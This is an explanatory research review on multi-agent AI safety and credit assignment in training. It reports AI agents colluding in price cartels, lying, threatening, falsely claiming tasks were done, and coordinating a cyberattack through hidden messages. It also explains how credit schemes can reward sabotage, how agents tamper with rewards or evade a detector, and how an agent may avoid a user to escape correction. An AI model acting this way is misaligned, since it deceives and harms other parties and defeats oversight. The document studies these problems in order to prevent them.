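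A business owner who asks for profit is also rarely asking for an illegal cartel, and may never find out about one. It is risky, too, for an agent's restraint to depend on whether it thinks the situation is real. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, pressured the real maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Still, the rates in Vending-Bench may overstate what the same model would do in a real shop if some of the misconduct depends on the model treating the world as a game.

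Researchers can test how much the instruction to win matters by removing it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models two secret tools in two four-player games. One tool was a private channel to one other player, and the other was a stream of strategic hints for the pair. They told the models that the tool was secret and unfair to everyone else, and the models could refuse without penalty. Ten of the twelve accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

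The researchers then removed the instruction to maximize survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. All eight open-weight models accepted as often as before. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still always accepted the private channel, but its acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hints. The instruction to win therefore accounts for much of the behaviour in some models, but the test detected no effect in others, perhaps because a game with a score already implies that the player should try to win.

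The two models that had refused the tools, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted them once the offer no longer called them unfair. Claude had also refused two fair tools that were open to all players, so its refusals aren't evidence that it was distinguishing fair help from unfair help. Accepting a tool doesn't by itself harm anyone, but when four small open models played with the tools, the partners coordinated against the other players and opened a lasting gap in the scores.

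An agent's assigned role can affect its behavior as much as its goal does. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management* describes an experiment in which one model had to get another to do a task it refused. Anthropic's models did not make threats, but the models from all other developers did, and Grok and Gemini also falsely reported that the task was complete. Calling the first model a manager instead of a peer led to high levels of coercion in the other developers' models. It also made the models more likely to suspect a test, so part of the effect may come from the models reacting to the artificial setting.

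### Where training comes in

Training still affects which prompts bring out this conduct. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed the lying, cartels and threats of earlier Claude models in the Vending-Bench Arena to training specific to business tasks and to training meant to make the models resistant to adversarial agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and by Anderson's account the behaviour disappeared. But Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often, and that it made less money.

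This is some of the best available evidence that training for competitive settings can make a model treat other actors worse. But two versions of a commercial model usually differ in many ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment, and the public account doesn't say what the training rewarded. The second kind of training is especially difficult for developers because they have good reason to want agents that others can't cheat. A model could learn to resist pressure by checking claims and refusing bad deals, or by deceiving and threatening others first, and a reward for the final balance wouldn't distinguish between the two approaches.

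Training agents to work together has its own dangers. In 2026, OpenAI agents used hidden messages to coordinate a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to serve as subordinates to other agents was an important reason they deferred so readily. An agent that defers readily is also easy for other agents to steer. Anderson also expects that rewarding agents for their share of a joint result will lead them to exaggerate their contributions or hide their work so that others can't claim it.

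## Rewarding an agent for its own contribution

Developers who want to reward agents for their share of a joint result have to work out what each agent's share is. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The standard methods define an agent's contribution as whatever it causes, including what it causes other people to do. Rewarding an agent only for its own contribution therefore doesn't necessarily give it less reason to influence them.

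### The credit assignment problem

The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the same reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* that this encourages free-riding, because an agent whose message added nothing gets the same reward as the agent that solved the problem. A similar problem arises when a single agent gets one reward for all the steps of a task, and most research on credit assignment in language models concerns that case. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 56 core methods of credit assignment published up to July 2026, and only four were for teams.

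Sometimes an agent leaves the environment before the result of its actions arrives. In a video game, a character might sacrifice itself so that its team can win a minute later. In *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call the problem of crediting such an agent posthumous credit assignment, and they train a network that passes the later reward back to agents no longer in the game.

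### Subtracting a counterfactual baseline

Suppose two agents write a report and a grader scores it from 0 to 1. The first agent would score 0.2 alone, the second would score 0.5 alone, and together they score 0.9. One natural measure of the first agent's contribution is how much the score would drop without it, which is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed this measure, the difference reward, in 1999. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, write it as

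Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, ⟨a₋ᵢ, cᵢ⟩)

Here s is the situation, a is the list of everyone's actions, and a₋ᵢ is that list without agent i's action. The default action cᵢ, such as doing nothing, replaces agent i's actual action. The second term is the counterfactual baseline.

Somebody has to choose the default action, and the choice can be awkward. What is the default move for a car on a motorway? Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids the question by averaging over the actions that the agent's own policy πᵢ might have chosen:

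AUᵢ = R(s, a) − E_{b ~ πᵢ}[R(s, ⟨a₋ᵢ, b⟩)]

If the first agent works half the time and idles half the time, the team's average score is 0.7. Working then earns 0.2 and idling earns −0.2. With idling as the default, the difference reward would be 0.4 for working and 0 for idling. In both cases, working earns 0.4 more than idling.

Both formulas require the developer to know what the team would have scored under a different action. COMA (Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, estimates this with a critic, a network that learns to predict the team's total future reward Q. The counterfactual advantage is

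Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | s) Q(s, ⟨a₋ᵢ, b⟩)

This is the aristocrat utility with predicted future reward in place of the immediate reward.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards can add up to more or less than the team's result. In the example, they are 0.4 and 0.7, or 1.1 in total. If two agents had each found the same correct answer, both difference rewards would be zero, because the team would have succeeded with either one alone.

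Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, always add up to the team's gain over having no agents at all. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, in every possible order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins. For a set N of n agents, where v(S) is the score of a group S, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

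The first agent adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 0.3. The second agent's value is 0.6, and the two values add up to 0.9.

Ten agents can join in more than three million orders, so nobody calculates this exactly for a large team. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) samples a limited number of groups and replaces the actions of absent agents with default ones. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods in the video game StarCraft II, especially on the harder tasks.

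### Removing one agent from a language-model team

The simplest way to estimate credit in a team of language models is to delete one agent's message and see how the reward changes. CCPO, the method of Li, Tian and colleagues, does this with a "Thinker" that writes out reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer to a mathematics problem. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward when the Solver works alone, so the Thinker gets no credit if the Solver would have been right anyway.

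Compared with a shared reward, CCPO raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1.0 to 2.2 points for four models, or 5 to 11 more problems out of 500. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these gains could be due to chance. Results elsewhere were mixed. One model's score on a small competition test fell from 57.5% to 45%, and another model did worse on MATH500 when trained with a different algorithm.

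The same researchers tested a method in which the agents rate their own and each other's contributions. The agent with the higher ratings gets slightly more reward if the answer is right and slightly less if it is wrong. An agent that is confident of success can therefore gain by rating itself highly and its partner poorly, much as Anderson expects. The researchers limit this effect by keeping the adjustment below 0.2, while a right answer is worth 2 more than a wrong one.

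*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies a similar idea, under the name SHARP, to a planner that hands out subtasks to workers. A worker's credit is the result with that worker minus the result with it masked out, which is a simpler formula than the Shapley value, although the paper describes the credit as Shapley-based. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. SHARP averaged 32.56 on four tests of research and question answering, against 30.81 for the best method that gave every agent the same reward. The share of worker calls that made the result worse fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

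In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026) trained three agents to describe the left, right and central regions of a chest X-ray and a fourth to combine their notes into a report. They compared a shared reward with a counterfactual reward, which credited each regional agent for how much worse the report was without its notes. The counterfactual reward did slightly worse on all seven measures in both datasets. For instance, one score for the accuracy of clinical findings was 0.518, compared with 0.556 for the shared reward.

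Baba and colleagues suggest that in normal use the fourth agent never has to write a report with notes missing. The difference in quality therefore depends partly on how well the agent copes with an unfamiliar situation, which has little to do with the value of the missing notes.

### Replaying the team from a recorded point

Replacing a message with another plausible one avoids that problem. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this method C3. C3 returns a recorded run to the moment before a message and has the same agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the task from each one, using a frozen snapshot of the current policies. A message's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other alternatives. If four alternatives averaged rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best would get a credit of 1 − 0.33 =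 0.67.

To check these credits, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 16 fresh continuations of each. C3's ranking from only four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference ranking, close to the 0.73 between two such reference rankings. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500 when answers were limited to 512 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 74.5% for a team trained with a method that gave every message in a run the same credit. The advantage was much smaller when answers could be four times as long. With that limit, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.26 points over four tests, compared with 1.17 for training with a critic. C3 was also poor at ranking the opening messages in a chain of ten agents, because changing the first message made little difference to the final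 answer.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) applied replay to a simulated fire that four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain. The simulator can repeat any step without one agent's water or firebreak while keeping the same random gusts of fire. When the gusts were not kept the same, the variance of the measured credit was 934 times larger.

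The table shows the results of training with four kinds of reward or credit. The burn score measures how much of the map burned and for how long.

| Training signal | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight paired training runs. The critics predicted the team's total reward well, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can predict the total well without learning much about one agent's action, because the total depends mostly on the fire.

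Replay gives the best evidence on credit, but developers can't use it for the other actors who matter most here. C3 is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, and a developer can't return a customer to the state of mind they were in before the assistant's last message.

Without that, a log may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example that can be adapted to customer support. Suppose an assistant sends half its customers guide A and the other half guide B, based on something about them that the log omits, and every ticket closes. The log would be the same whether guide A would have worked for all the customers and guide B for only half of them, or the other way round.

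### Separating skill from luck

An agent's reward also depends on chance, including the unpredictable choices of the people it deals with. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, try to separate this luck from skill by treating an agent's actions as members of a team. They ask how the result would have changed if the agent had acted differently at some steps while chance events stayed the same wherever possible. They then use Shapley values to divide the difference among the actions.

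In one test, an agent makes 100 choices, and the first leads to a "skill" or a "luck" branch. On the skill branch, the last choice decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward, whatever the agent does later. The new method correctly gives an agent that wins the toss no credit for its last choice. Several older methods learned the task as well or better when the rewards had no added noise, but the new method did best with added noise.

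The credit still depends on the baseline policy. The researchers calculated credit for an agent that fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step earned similar credit when the baseline was an agent that moves at random. The steps after the door earned almost no credit when the baseline was instead an agent that already knows how to walk to the goal but ignores walls.

### Does this credit remove the influence incentive?

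In the invented support-ticket example, 10% of tickets close if the assistant does nothing, and the difference reward subtracts that baseline. The table also shows the aristocrat utility for an assistant that currently chooses each of the five actions equally often, and so closes 60.8% of tickets on average.

| Action | Expected reward | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
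| Persuade | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Teach | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Fix | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.51 |

Restrict still ranks first. Both columns subtract the same number from every action's reward, so the ranking and the gaps between actions don't change. The assistant's instrumental control incentive on the user's means of keeping the ticket open is therefore as strong as before. Switching from the lockout to Persuade, the next best action, would lower the assistant's reward by 0.20 in every column.

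This holds for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the agent's action. On average, the baseline contributes the following to the update of the policy's parameters θ:

Σ_a π(a) ∇_θ log π(a) × b = b ∇_θ Σ_a π(a) = b ∇_θ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the baseline cancels out. Li, Tian and colleagues prove this for CCPO, and Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that their method leaves the best policy unchanged. This is usually useful, because the team can learn from less noisy credit without learning to do something different. But if the original reward favours locking users out, the credit will also favour it.

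Developers might instead treat the user as another member of the team. The difference reward holds other agents' actions fixed, so it would hold the user's click fixed. Because the outcome reward depends only on whether that click closes the ticket, every action the assistant takes would earn zero. This removes the incentive to lock users out, but also the incentive to repair the router. Keeping only the incentive to repair requires a method that can separate the two, such as a path-specific objective, which counts an action's effects only along chosen causal paths.

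More accurate credit may even make the problem worse. If a hundred support agents shared one reward, a single agent might never discover that its lockouts were closing tickets, but a difference reward would make this obvious. Separating skill from luck wouldn't help either, since a lockout that reliably closes tickets counts as skill. With C3, an agent that misled a teammate into giving a rewarded answer would earn credit equal to the reward the deception added.

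### When credit rewards sabotage

So far, the agent has been unable to affect the baseline. If it can lower the baseline, it has an incentive to do so. In the report-writing example, suppose the first agent keeps its notes in a private shorthand and gradually moves shared material into those notes. The team still scores 0.9, but the second agent would now score only 0.3 alone.

| | Before | After |
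|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second agent alone | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both together | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First agent's difference reward | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First agent's Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second agent's Shapley value | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first agent has contributed nothing new, yet it gets more credit under both measures. It would gain even if the sabotage harmed the report, as long as the joint score stayed above 0.7. A shared reward would not create this incentive, because sabotage would at best leave the agent's reward at 0.9.

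An agent could lower the baseline by making a teammate dependent on it, or by blocking its teammates outright, as the agents in Anthropic's experiment did to their rivals. SHARP's planner could also gain from dependence. If it gives two workers the same question and both answer correctly, removing either one changes nothing, so neither the workers nor the planner earn any marginal credit. If it splits the question so that the answer fails without both halves, they all earn credit. The planner therefore earns more credit from a plan with no backup, as long as the plan works.

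The wildfire simulation contains a similar loophole. An aircraft can't drop water if a ground crew is within one cell, so a crew can block a drop by moving that close. Moghaddasi calculates the crew's credit by removing only the crew's own firefighting, which leaves the aircraft's drop blocked. A crew that stops an aircraft from wetting nine cells and wets one of them itself gets credit for that cell and no immediate blame for the other eight. The loophole doesn't mean that any crew learned to use it, and the difference reward improved firefighting overall.

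Economists have studied the same problem among employees. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), Edward Lazear argued that workers who are paid according to their performance relative to colleagues can gain by harming their colleagues' work as well as by improving their own. Smaller pay differences can therefore benefit a firm, even though they weaken the reward for effort. A shared reward is the extreme case of equal pay. The parallel isn't exact, because a difference reward also falls when sabotage damages the joint result enough.

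### Keeping the baseline out of reach

One safeguard is to use each baseline only to evaluate the action it was computed for. Suppose the first agent hides its notes on Monday and the team writes the report on Tuesday. COMA evaluates Monday's action by the team's total future reward, which is 0.9 whether or not the agent hides its notes, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them. If the developer instead gives the agent Tuesday's difference reward and trains it to maximize the sum of its rewards, hiding the notes raises that sum from 0.4 to 0.6.

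Castellini and colleagues add up credits over time, using the aristocrat utility, and argue that this leaves the expected update the same as under a shared reward. Their proof assumes that later baselines are independent of the agent's earlier actions, which isn't true in general. Suppose an agent's first action determines whether the team earns 1 or 0 at the next step, regardless of what the agent does at that step. The agent would learn the better first action from a shared reward, but the aristocrat utility is zero at both steps whichever action it takes first, so it can't learn which one is better.

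If agents collect credit as a reward, or if a developer keeps the agents with the most credit, the baseline needs stronger protection. The developer could save a frozen copy of the partner before training begins and run it alone in a clean copy of the workspace. In the example, that copy would still score 0.5 no matter what the first agent did to the real partner or its files. Sabotage would then leave the first agent's difference reward at 0.4, or lower it if the report suffered.

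Current methods offer only part of this protection. In CCPO, the Solver's unaided answer doesn't depend on the Thinker's current message, but the two keep training together, so the Solver could come to rely on the Thinker. After training, removing the Thinker lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 points in three teams. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the Solver used the Thinker's messages, but the same gap would appear if the Solver had become worse at working alone. C3 freezes the policies for only one round of training at a time.

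A frozen copy of the partner can become outdated. If the real partner improves until it could score 0.7 alone, the old baseline of 0.5 will make the first agent look more useful than it is. This error matters if someone is paying for the agent's contribution. It matters less in training, because it adds the same amount to the credit for every action and so doesn't change their ranking.

A company can't observe what would have happened to the same customer without the assistant, but it could estimate this baseline from a randomly chosen group of customers who never use the assistant. The assistant would also have to be unable to influence those customers. If it could edit the public help pages, it could stop the 10% of users who fix their own faults from doing so. Its difference reward for each ticket it closed would then rise from 0.9 to 1.

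## Removing the reward that flows through other people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes counting an action's effect on reward along some causal routes and ignoring the rest. For example, a path-specific objective could reward a support assistant for repairing a fault but not for changing the user's mind.

### Delicate states

The routes to ignore are those that pass through a delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should reward. A market price can also be delicate, because the law may forbid a trading program from trying to move it.

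The method also needs the state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while subject to many competing influences.

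### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

In ordinary training, the score of an action a is

E[U(a, Z_a)]

Here U is the total reward, Z is the delicate state, and Z_a is how that state evolves if the agent takes action a. The path-specific objective replaces Z_a with Z_ā, which is how the state would have evolved if the agent had taken a default action ā, such as doing nothing:

E[U(a, Z_ā)]

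The action can still affect the reward in every way that doesn't involve Z. The full definition also subtracts the reward for the default action, but that number is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the ranking. In a task with several steps, the calculation assumes that the agent follows its current policy after this action.

This cuts every path in the causal diagram from the decision to Z, including indirect paths through the rest of the world. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z, by the graphical criterion.

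The developer has to estimate Z_ā, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

| Default | Estimate of the delicate state | Example for a news recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulate what would happen under a trusted policy | Readers' tastes after random recommendations |
| State baseline | Apply a rule for how the state usually changes | Each reader's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step |
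| Fixed state | Assume that the state doesn't change | Readers' tastes today |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. With any of the three, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by influencing the estimate, as it can with a difference reward whose baseline it can lower.

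### Pushing a person into the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or barge the person into the water:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward of 1, episode ends | Reward of 1, episode ends |
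| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Under this assumption, barging gains nothing because the short way would still look blocked, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

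A penalty of 11 for barging would also work here, since it would reduce the ordinary agent's total to −1. But somebody would have to foresee the barging and decide how bad it is, which is much harder when the agent affects something like a person's beliefs.

The path-specific agent still responds to changes it didn't seek. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. A limitation is that the objective, which gives the agent no reason to push the person in, also gives it no reason to rescue them.

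### Back to the support ticket

In the support-ticket example, the developers could treat as delicate both the user's willingness to close an unrepaired ticket and the user's means of keeping it open. By default, users close only repaired tickets, so each action's score is the share of faults it repairs. The last column of the table shows the result if the developers hold everything about the user at its default, including what the user knows about the system.

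| Action | Outcome reward | Willingness and means held at default | Everything about the user held at default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fix | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Persuade | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Restrict | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The middle column matches how a user with a broken router would rank the actions. In the last column, Teach scores no better than doing nothing and worse than Restrict, which repairs a fifth of the faults. A cautious developer who excludes all reward that flows through the person would therefore train the assistant to stop teaching.

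The better ranking depends on separating the user's knowledge from their willingness, which can be hard to do with real messages. Suppose the assistant tells the user that a flashing red light is normal. This teaches the user something if it is true, but persuades them to accept a fault if it is false. The developers would need a way to check which beliefs are true before they could let the assistant earn reward by changing what the user knows.

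Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found a similar trade-off in two simple games. In one, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. A rival sees whether the player defends or retreats and then decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. An ordinary agent always defends to hide its weakness and earns 2.9 on average. When its objective excludes the reward that depends on the rival's decision, the agent retreats when weak and earns 2.8 on average, so honesty reduces its earnings only slightly.

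In the other game, a player knows a number that its partner has to guess, and the player earns a reward only through that guess. A correct guess is usually best for both, but in 10% of games the player gains more by misleading its partner. Removing the reward that flows through the partner's guess leaves the player with nothing to learn and the partner with no information.

Sahbane and colleagues got better results from shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. It found the best honest policy in both games. But the check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games, and the method had to start from a policy already known to be safe.

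### Frozen preferences and predicted clicks

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit the same scheme. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The developers train a separate model to learn a user's preferences, freeze it, and reward the recommender whenever the model predicts a click. This is a fixed-state default, because the reward is calculated as if the user's preferences stayed the same whatever the recommender does.

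The model must predict what the original user would click. If the developers train it on long sessions, it may learn how earlier posts changed people's opinions, and the recommender could again earn reward by changing those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts shown one at a time.

Freezing the model removes the reward for giving users new weaknesses but not the reward for exploiting those they already have. If people click on misleading headlines, an accurate model will predict those clicks. Similarly, a frozen model of past support customers would still give Persuade a score of 0.72, because past customers could be talked into closing tickets. To lower that score to 0.30, the developers would have to hold the user's willingness at its default within the conversation itself.

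Freezing an agent's objective can also give it a reason to avoid people. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for collecting rocks. A user will correct the reward if the agent passes by. If the agent judges all future events by its current reward and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user so that it can keep collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its reward will never change, it has no reason to avoid or seek out the user.

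Everitt and colleagues propose a policy baseline as an alternative. The agent predicts which reward the user would have given it under a safe policy, such as walking straight to the user and staying there, and then maximizes that reward. It has no incentive to change the user's answer, but it may still have an incentive to learn more about that answer. They warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

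### Decoupled approval

Approval is harder to protect, because the agent may influence the person or device that gives it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action the overseer judges. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the rating.

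Here is an invented example. An agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, tampering earns 5 and working earns 1. Now suppose the agent decouples the two and chooses each action half the time. The bonus of 5 arrives in half of all cases, whichever action the overseer is judging:

- rating for work: 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5
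- rating for tampering: 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

Work correctly leads by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, the expected update is the same as it would be without tampering. The added amount cancels out for the same reason that an ordinary baseline does in credit assignment.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with that feedback by pushing them. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task with secure rewards.

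| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval with a one-step horizon, which removed the incentive to seek out chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering, bringing the tampering rate to 6%, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector had caught nearly all tampering by an earlier agent, but the agent trained against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

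The proof may not hold for persuasion. Suppose tampering adds 5 only to ratings of tampering itself, as when a flattering message convinces an overseer that flattery is good service. In the example, tampering would be rated 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and work would be rated 1. Work would be rated higher only if the agent tampered less than 20% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work when such actions are rare enough, but they leave the proof to later research. An overseer may also find it hard to judge an action that never happened.

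### Harm without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues, where selecting the most accurate recommenders had sped up changes in users' interests. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty by being useful. The outer loop compared recommenders by how well they would have done if preferences had followed the default.

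Over 100 runs, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. Accuracy and the shift in loyalty were about the same as without the change. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, looked better at first but ended with more drift, apparently because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

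Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, and even under random recommendations, because the simulation makes users more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users the same topics, so it changes their preferences faster even without an incentive to do so. Preferences in this simulation are not stable, so removing the incentive to change them can't protect them.

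Farquhar and colleagues suggest that real recommenders could have the same problem if the content that most interests a user also radicalizes them. If the support assistant's most reliable repair happened to lock users out of their accounts, the path-specific score would not penalize the lockout. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which takes only one bad case. Farquhar and colleagues point out that earlier methods also assumed stability without acknowledging it.

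A developer can also overlook a delicate state. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser whose messages gradually increase how much a person relies on it. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

ε_new = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.2 for η and 0.05 for δ, a person who starts out independent follows the advice 20% of the time after one message and 46% after three. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking whether each message changes the person's next action would miss it.

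Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval in each round will cultivate reliance if it gives enough weight to later rounds. In one worked example, the best policy never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Resetting the memory often enough removes the incentive, although it doesn't recover what the person has already lost. A path-specific objective could instead treat reliance as delicate and score the adviser as if reliance had not grown. Both ideas remain theoretical.

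### What experiments cannot measure

The path-specific score can require information that no experiment provides. Suppose the assistant partly repairs a router with its first message. The repair makes the ticket more likely to close and improves the user's mood. If mood is delicate, the score depends on whether this user would close the ticket with the partial repair but in the mood they would have had without it. The company can randomize who gets the repair but can't observe the same user both with and without it.

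Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this problem generally arises in tasks with more than one step. It occurs when something the agent changes affects the reward by both a permitted and an excluded route. In a simulation, the developer can calculate the score directly. Elsewhere, the developer needs further assumptions about cause and effect and must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is difficult for beliefs and moods.

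An inaccurate default can distort the scores without restoring the incentive. Suppose the support company wrongly estimates that 30% of users would close an unrepaired ticket without persuasion. The scores become 0.79 for Teach, 0.72 for Fix, 0.51 for Persuade and 0.44 for Restrict. The order is unchanged because the assistant still can't gain by changing anyone's willingness. Path-specific objectives are therefore more practical than they might seem given the measurement problem, provided the developers have drawn the right diagram.

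### Whose preferences count?

Holding preferences at a default assumes that the default is the right standard for judging the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question this assumption. They let a person's reward function R_θ vary with the person's state of mind θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An agent's total score is then

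Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t and a_t is the agent's action. The formula is incomplete until somebody decides which θ should judge each step.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now rates being shown them at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at +100. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, showing him the theories for three steps scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system converts him. Scoring every step by his current preferences favours leaving him alone, but if he already believed the theories, the same rule would favour keeping him a conspiracy theorist.

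Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man who longs to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will urge him to write, and he will come to hate the life it helped him choose. In a third example, clickbait earns a recommender more reward now but makes users distrust it later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

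| Objective | Preferences that judge the agent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts Bob if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock in old preferences, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can't aim for better preferences than those, and can still mislead Derek |
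| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system may not alter how they evolve | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, ignoring later steps | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A set that somebody has judged to be correct | Requires that judgement, and can still push the person away from those preferences |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

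Existing training methods resemble some of these rows. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long session uses something like real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it could have influenced them. In path-specific objectives, a fixed-state default corresponds to initial reward, and a policy baseline corresponds to natural shifts reward.

Derek's case shows why holding preferences at a default is not enough. The assistant gains nothing from changing his tastes, but the life he asked for changes them anyway. A fixed standard can also prevent welcome change. If a therapy chatbot learned a user's preferences while the user still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, it might keep encouraging ways of thinking that the user would otherwise have come to question.

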